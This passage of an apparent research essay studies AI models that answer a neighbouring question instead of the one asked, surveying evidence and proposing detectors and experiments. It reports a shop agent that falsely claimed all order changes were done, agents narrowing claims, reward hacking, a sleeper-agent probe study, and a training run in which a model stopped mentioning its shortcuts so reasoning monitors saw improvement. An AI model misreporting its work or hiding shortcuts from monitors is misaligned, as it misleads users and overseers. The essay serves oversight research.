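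The agents' responses to criticism are more suggestive. They could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and their own review subagent never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, even when the criticism was about the basic design. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, noticed that its agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." The agents seem to have moved towards claims that an evaluator would find harder to fault. But failed experiments also led them to narrow their claims, and the study didn't separate the two influences.

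Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. Some of their collaborators thought that settling so early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what its designers wanted. The core team disagreed because they reserved the term for papers that deceive reviewers. A repeat of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures.

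The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

### Tasks that quietly shrink

AI agents can also do less than they were asked and report success. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated customer asked a shop's agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple v-neck in size S. The agent left one pending order unchanged but replied, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." The customer was satisfied, and a human panel rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7.

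In effect, the agent changed only some of the orders when the customer had asked for all of them, and it didn't disclose this. It may have missed one by accident, so this isn't good evidence of substitution, but it does show that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an agent did the whole task. An automatic check of what the agent had done was enough to catch the failure without an expert, because this task, unlike an Erdős problem, had a definite end state.

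*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) reports a more literal case, in which a model helping to organize an expert's yes-or-no questions for a decision initially replaced them with more general ones. General questions can hide important differences. For example, the model asked whether a team had identified potential partners, but a team can identify partners without having any relationship with them, and that carries a different risk. The paper concludes that experts need to review and adjust such questions.

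*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) finds that research agents frequently write oversimplified statements that their cited sources don't really support. This is a different fault from answering the wrong question, since an agent can overstate its answer to the question it was asked. But a reader who doesn't open the sources would miss either fault.

### What experts know and don't know

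Expert checks seem most useful when a judgment depends on the whole answer. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) compared a tax expert's grades with those language models gave to tax strategies written by other models. The rank correlations were between 0.30 and 0.48 for the three strongest models. When the task was to grade a single step, the correlation was 0.89. One model, Claude 4, graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did. The study didn't look for answers to the wrong question, but the pattern is similar to Aletheia's, where every step of a proof could be correct while the whole proof didn't answer the question asked. The clinician who graded the NHS medication reviews found a similar fault in recommendations that matched the guideline but didn't suit the patient.

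Experts can only compare an answer with what they know about the question. DeepMind's mathematicians had already judged the Erdős-75 proof correct when people outside the team recognized that the problem was wrong. The team once counted nine new results that Aletheia had found by itself. That count fell to five by the time of the first report and to four in the companion paper, after the team reclassified one result as a rediscovery. Experts also have to reconstruct what Erdős intended, since nobody can ask him.

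An expert can also know of an intention that the question doesn't state, and the agent, like Aletheia, was partly being compared with such an intention. In a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a review, Africa remarked that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". The point he described included a space of personality traits that researchers could search when training future models. The agent's instructions asked for a way to measure and control such traits, but they didn't mention that use.

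Expert attention is also scarce. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked, and that no human will read. If one of those papers proves the wrong statement, the only check on it may come from an AI verifier that makes the same mistake.

A doctor reading the reply to the son would have an easier job than the mathematicians did, because she would see at once that a dose doesn't tell him whether his mother should switch. But if he was asking because his mother could no longer get to the clinic for her blood tests, and he hadn't said so, the doctor might approve a careful answer about bleeding risk that left out what he most needed to know.

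## How the drift could be detected

A doctor could spot the dosing reply by reading it, but she couldn't read the thousands of replies it might take to learn whether training makes such replies more common. There are less laborious ways to determine which question a reply answers (link 1) and whether it discloses the change (link 4). Testing what caused the change (link 3), and whether evaluators' confidence contributed (link 2), requires an experiment.

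Most methods for detecting the drift were developed for related problems. Developers use answer-relevance scores to test chatbots that look things up, and language researchers built evasion classifiers for political interviews. Safety researchers have tried probes and reasoning monitors on faulty programs and reward hacking. None of that work measured question substitution in a model trained for approval, so any estimate of how well the methods would work here is partly a guess. The experiment to test what causes the drift has been proposed but not run.

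### Guessing the question from the answer

In blind reconstruction, a reader sees only the reply and writes down the question it answers. Someone else then compares that question with the original. From the dosing reply, most readers would probably write something like "What dose of apixaban should an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kilograms take?", which is not what the son asked. Rogers and Norton's pretest, in which readers matched the speech to one of four questions, was a multiple-choice version of this. Multiple choice is easier to score, but the researcher has to guess the substitute question in advance to include it as an option.

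A language model can also do the reconstructing. Developers already use a score called answer relevance that works this way, and *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) gives the procedure. A language model receives the reply with the instruction "Generate a question for the given answer" and produces N questions. Another model converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity to the original question:

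answer relevance = (1/N) × Σ cos(E(q), E(qᵢ))

Here q is the original question, qᵢ is the i-th reconstructed one, E gives the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that the score does not depend on factual accuracy, which is useful here because the dosing reply is accurate.

The weak point is the comparison. An embedding that only counts words would give the son's question, "Should my mother switch from warfarin to apixaban?", a cosine of 5/√(8 × 10), or 0.56, with "What dose of apixaban should my mother take after warfarin?", because the questions have eight and ten words and share five. Its cosine with "Is it worth changing Mum's blood thinner?" would be 0 because they share no words, even though they ask much the same thing. Modern embeddings would do far better on the paraphrase,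 but they also tend to put questions about the same drugs and the same patient close together. A substitute question is usually on the same topic, so the score is likely to be least reliable when the model has answered one.

*SCORE* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by masking specialist terms that would otherwise inflate the similarity. In the word-counting example, masking the names of the two drugs lowers the dosing question's score from 0.56 to 0.43. A stricter comparison would replace similarity with a check of whether a perfect answer to the reconstructed question would also settle the original one. The dosing question would fail this check, because a perfect answer about the dose wouldn't tell the son whether to switch.

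The wording of the instruction matters too. SCORE asks for questions to which the reply would be an appropriate answer, whereas *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* describes plausible questions that could lead to the reply. Under the second wording, a language model that has seen many chatbots give a dose when asked about switching might correctly guess that the son had asked about switching, and the score would then not show the drift.

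A reply can also restate the question. If the dosing reply opens with "Whether your mother should switch depends on several things", the reconstruction may just copy that sentence. One remedy is to reconstruct a question from each paragraph separately. SCORE uses a related check that removes one paragraph or bullet point at a time and measures how much the reply's relevance falls. This could show that a long reply mentions the switch only in half a sentence about bleeding risk.

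Before relying on any of these scores, researchers would have to test them on replies that people had already sorted into direct answers and substitutes, because even a good direct answer rarely lets a reader work out the exact question. For example, a full reply to the son might advise against switching and add the dose in case his doctor disagrees, and a reader could reasonably infer either question from it.

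Blind reconstruction would miss cases where the original wording doesn't capture what the asker meant. In the Aletheia audit, the reconstructed problem might contain the same ambiguous word as the original, so the two would seem to match. Defining every term in the reconstruction would help only if someone also defined the terms in the original. Blind reconstruction would also miss most of the faulty programs that passed raters' simple tests, because a program that handles only simple inputs still looks like an attempt at the full problem.

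### Classifiers built for politicians

A classifier takes a question and its answer together and labels how well they match. *I Never Said That* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for training such classifiers. The dataset, now known as CLARITY, has 3,445 pairs of questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents between 2006 and 2023. Interviewers often ask several things at once, so the researchers used ChatGPT to split these questions into single ones. Three annotators, supervised by a political science expert, checked the splits and labelled the answers.

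Each answer gets one of nine evasion labels, and that label determines which of three clarity labels it gets. The researchers illustrate some of the labels with replies to the question "Have you seen my chocolates?"

| Clarity label | Evasion labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit | The kids ate them |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, partial, dodging, deflection | The children were in your room this morning (implicit); you shouldn't keep chocolates all around the house (deflection) |
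| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance, asking for clarification | I don't know (claiming ignorance) |

The scheme separates open refusals from answers that only look responsive, so it covers link 4 as well as link 1. The dosing reply would probably count as deflection, since it stays on the subject but makes a different point. The annotators didn't have to judge whether a speaker meant to evade, which suits chatbots because they can answer a different question without meaning to.

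Two kinds of reply fit the nine-label scheme badly. The first is a reply in which a chatbot openly declines to judge the switch and then gives the dose. It both declines and answers something else, but it can get only one label. The second is a correct answer to an unintended reading of the question, like many of the proofs in the Aletheia audit. None of the nine labels covers this, although an older list of twelve evasion techniques, which Thomas and colleagues drew on, included it as "literalism", meaning an answer to a literal aspect of a question that wasn't meant literally.

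People find the finer distinctions hard. Agreement between the annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.64 for the clarity labels and 0.48 for the evasion labels. The annotators almost never confused a clear reply with a clear non-reply, and most of their disagreements involved ambivalent answers.

*SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 124 teams registered to build classifiers from this dataset. Scores were macro-F1, which combines precision (the share of answers given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of answers deserving a label that get it) and averages the result over the labels. The scoring was lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched any annotator's label. The best score was 0.89 for clarity and 0.68 for evasion. The winning team prompted a language model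 to choose among the nine evasion labels, then derived the clarity label from that choice.

Those scores were also well above the median for clarity, which was 0.72 according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes the third-placed system. The errors that matter most for substitution are evasive answers that pass as clear. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system's main difficulty was telling ambivalent answers from clear replies. The precision and recall of the CSE-UOI system's first stage imply that it accepted 98 of 237 answers as clear replies, 23 of them wrongly. It therefore missed about 15% of the answers that weren't clear replies and wrongly flagged about 12% of those that were. A later stage improved both precision and recall.

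Error rates like these are a bigger problem for a chatbot's answers than for a president's. In the competition's training data, 59% of answers were ambivalent. Suppose a chatbot answers a different question from the one asked in only 50 of 1,000 replies and answers directly in the rest. With the same error rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 42 of the 50 but wrongly flag about 112 direct replies, so only 27% of its flags would be right and a person would have to check them.

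The error rates might well be higher on fluent near-misses. The dosing reply is specific, confident and free of political talking points, so a classifier trained on presidents' answers could easily take it for an explicit answer. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that partial answers, another kind of near-miss, make up only 2% of the data. Lu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the reward model they tested, which did no better than chance at penalizing slight drift.

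One way to check is to keep the reply fixed and change the question. A good classifier should label the dosing reply explicit when someone asks for the dose, and ambivalent when someone asks about switching. If the label doesn't change, the classifier is relying on the style of the reply. The CLARITY annotators passed a similar test, in which the researchers mixed in 31 question-and-answer pairs they had altered to suggest the wrong label. The competition scores don't show whether the classifiers would do as well.

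### An experiment on the cause

A count of substituted questions can't show where they came from. An experiment that tested all four links could go as follows:

1. Collect several hundred questions, each with a neighbouring question on the same topic, such as whether to switch to apixaban and what dose to take.
2. Show evaluators answers to both questions in each pair, and ask how sure they are that each answer is right. Have experts establish separately which answers are right.
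3. Take one version of a model from before training for approval and one from after it, and sample replies to the same prompts from both.
4. Have graders who don't know which version wrote a reply decide which question it answers and whether it admits to a change.
5. Repeat step 3 with a sentence in the prompt about who will evaluate the reply, and change only that sentence.

The graders in step 4 should keep the question in view, which helped Rogers and Norton's listeners to remember it.

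Step 2 needs a payment scheme under which raters earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence. In Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF, raters who judged programs could earn more by claiming certainty than by admitting doubt. A standard alternative deducts money in proportion to the squared error. If the deduction is $4 times the squared error, a rater who has no idea whether an answer is correct loses $2 on average by claiming certainty, but $1 by saying 50%. The resulting ratings would show, for every pair, how much surer evaluators are about the neighbouring question than about the one in the prompt.

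If the hypothesis is right, substitution should rise most on prompts where evaluators are much surer about the neighbouring question than about the one asked, and little or not at all where they are equally sure about both. If it rose equally on all prompts, training would still be a likely cause, but evaluators' confidence wouldn't explain the rise.

Telling the model that a geriatrician will mark the reply could make it more technical or more cautious for reasons unrelated to the choice of question. A better test would compare two evaluators of equal standing: a pharmacist who checks doses every day but has never advised anyone on changing drugs, and a geriatrician who advises on changes but leaves dosing to the pharmacist. If the model answers whatever its evaluator can judge, the pharmacist's description should produce more dosing replies. An irrelevant detail, such as the evaluator's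 home town, should make no difference.

A prompt is a weak way to change what a model expects, and the model may ignore it. A stronger test would fine-tune copies of the model on documents that make opposite claims about the evaluator, as Højmark and colleagues did with contrastive beliefs. But even that test would miss a fixed habit of giving dosing replies. If training has made those replies more common, the model may give them no matter who is marking, so a null result in step 5 wouldn't rule out the hypothesis.

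To catch a habit, researchers would have to vary the evaluators during training. They could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, giving one copy's evaluators the drug label and the other's a careful summary of the evidence on switching. If the second copy gave fewer dosing replies, the likely cause would be the difference in what the evaluators could judge. This design is the most convincing but also the most expensive, because it needs two sets of human verdicts and two training runs, and preferably several of each. Wen and colleagues list the lack of evaluators with differing ability as a limitation of their study.

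Several other explanations could produce the same results, and each needs its own control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model can't answer the intended question | Tell the same version to answer only that question, and keep the prompts on which it then does well |
| Questions that are easy to judge are also easy to answer | Include pairs in which the question that is easier to judge is harder to answer |
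| The prompt is ambiguous | Have several readers restate each prompt before anyone sees a reply, and keep the prompts on which they agree |
| Training improved the model in general | Train another copy to give correct answers, using questions that experts have already settled |
| Any further training changes the replies | Train another copy on the same scores, shuffled at random among the replies to each prompt |
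| The model is adapting to its reader | Name the son as the reader in every version and change only the evaluator |

The first control could make the experiment underestimate how common substitution is, because the questions a model answers well when told to answer them may be the ones it is least likely to avoid. The third has a similar problem, because training might affect how a model reads ambiguous prompts. Researchers could keep those prompts as a separate group instead of discarding them.

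### How many answers it would take

Suppose training raises the substitution rate from 5% to 10%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, 7.5%. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). The result is about 435 answers from each version of the model.

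That assumes perfect grading. With the error rates of the CSE-UOI system's first stage, true rates of 5% and 10% would be measured as about 15% and 19%, because most flagged replies would be direct answers. The study would then need nearly 1,700 answers per group. Accurate grading by people might be cheaper than collecting enough answers to make up for a poor classifier.

The sample-size calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. Ten replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than ten replies to different prompts. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.3, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many answers, or about 1,610.

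Using the same prompts for both versions reduces the number of prompts needed, because prompts on which nothing changes no longer add noise. Suppose each version answers every prompt once, and training introduces a substitution on 7% of prompts and removes one on 2%. The rate still goes from 5% to 10%, but about 280 prompts are enough to detect the increase.

The most important test is whether substitution increases more on prompts where evaluators are surer about the neighbouring question, and it needs more data. Suppose the substitution rate doubles from 5% to 10% on those prompts and stays at 5% on the others. Showing that the first change is bigger than the second takes about 730 independent answers in each of four groups, or 2,920 in all. A study with 435 answers per version could detect an increase in substitution but would probably be too small to tie it to evaluators' confidence.

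### Probes

A reply can show which question the model answered, but not how the model came to answer that one. Some researchers therefore look for signals inside the model. One tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could pick out the incorrect programs that their model wrote after RLHF. They adapted a method from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), which starts with two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations for one text from those for the other gives a direction in activation space. The method then measures how far the activations for a new program lie along that direction.

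The original method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It scored 99.3% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen flawed program as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried several settings, but even the best version did no better than chance on their own model.

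One plausible reason is that the sleeper agent had two distinct modes, and its activations differed depending on whether the trigger was present. A model that has drifted into writing programs that pass simple tests may have no separate mode for the bad programs, and may not represent them as bad at all. The same could be true of a chatbot that has learned to give doses, and a probe for dishonesty would then show nothing unusual in the dosing reply.

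This was one kind of probe on one programming task, so it doesn't show that probes can't work. A probe for substitution could look more specifically for which question the model is treating as the one to answer. Researchers could train it on replies for which they had told the model to address either the switch or the dose, then apply it to replies written without such instructions. If the activations indicated the switch while the model read the son's message, but the reply gave the dose, it would be less likely that the model had simply misread the message. However, the probe might detect only that the model was about to write about doses, which anyone could learn from the reply.

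### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had one language model read another's reasoning for signs of reward hacking in programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs, and the monitor could be weaker than the model it was watching. Researchers could use the same approach to look for reinterpretation. A remark such as "switching is hard to call, but I can back up a dose" in the reasoning before the dosing reply would be unusually direct evidence for links 2 and 3.

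Training can remove such remarks without removing the behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, features of solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

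If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model's own remarks would therefore have shown a modest improvement while the problem got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run, though this compares only two runs. Google treats the incident as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

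If raters or a reward model see the reasoning along with the reply, a remark about avoiding the son's question would presumably lower the score, and training would teach the model to leave it out. Researchers looking for question substitution should therefore use a model whose reasoning never affected its reward. Even then, finding no such remarks would be weak evidence. The model in Google's run already took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start, and a chatbot with a habit of giving doses could change the question without mentioning it. Some models can also control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is especially good at this, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

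Checking how the reasoning restates the task may be more productive. Models often begin by paraphrasing the request, and a monitor could compare that paraphrase with the original, as in blind reconstruction. If the son's question about switching became "the user wants to know about apixaban for an elderly patient", the shift may have started there. Researchers could test this by editing the paraphrase to mention the switch and letting the model continue. If it then advised on the switch, the paraphrase probably caused the shift. If it still gave the dose, the cause was elsewhere, and the written reasoning wouldn't show it.
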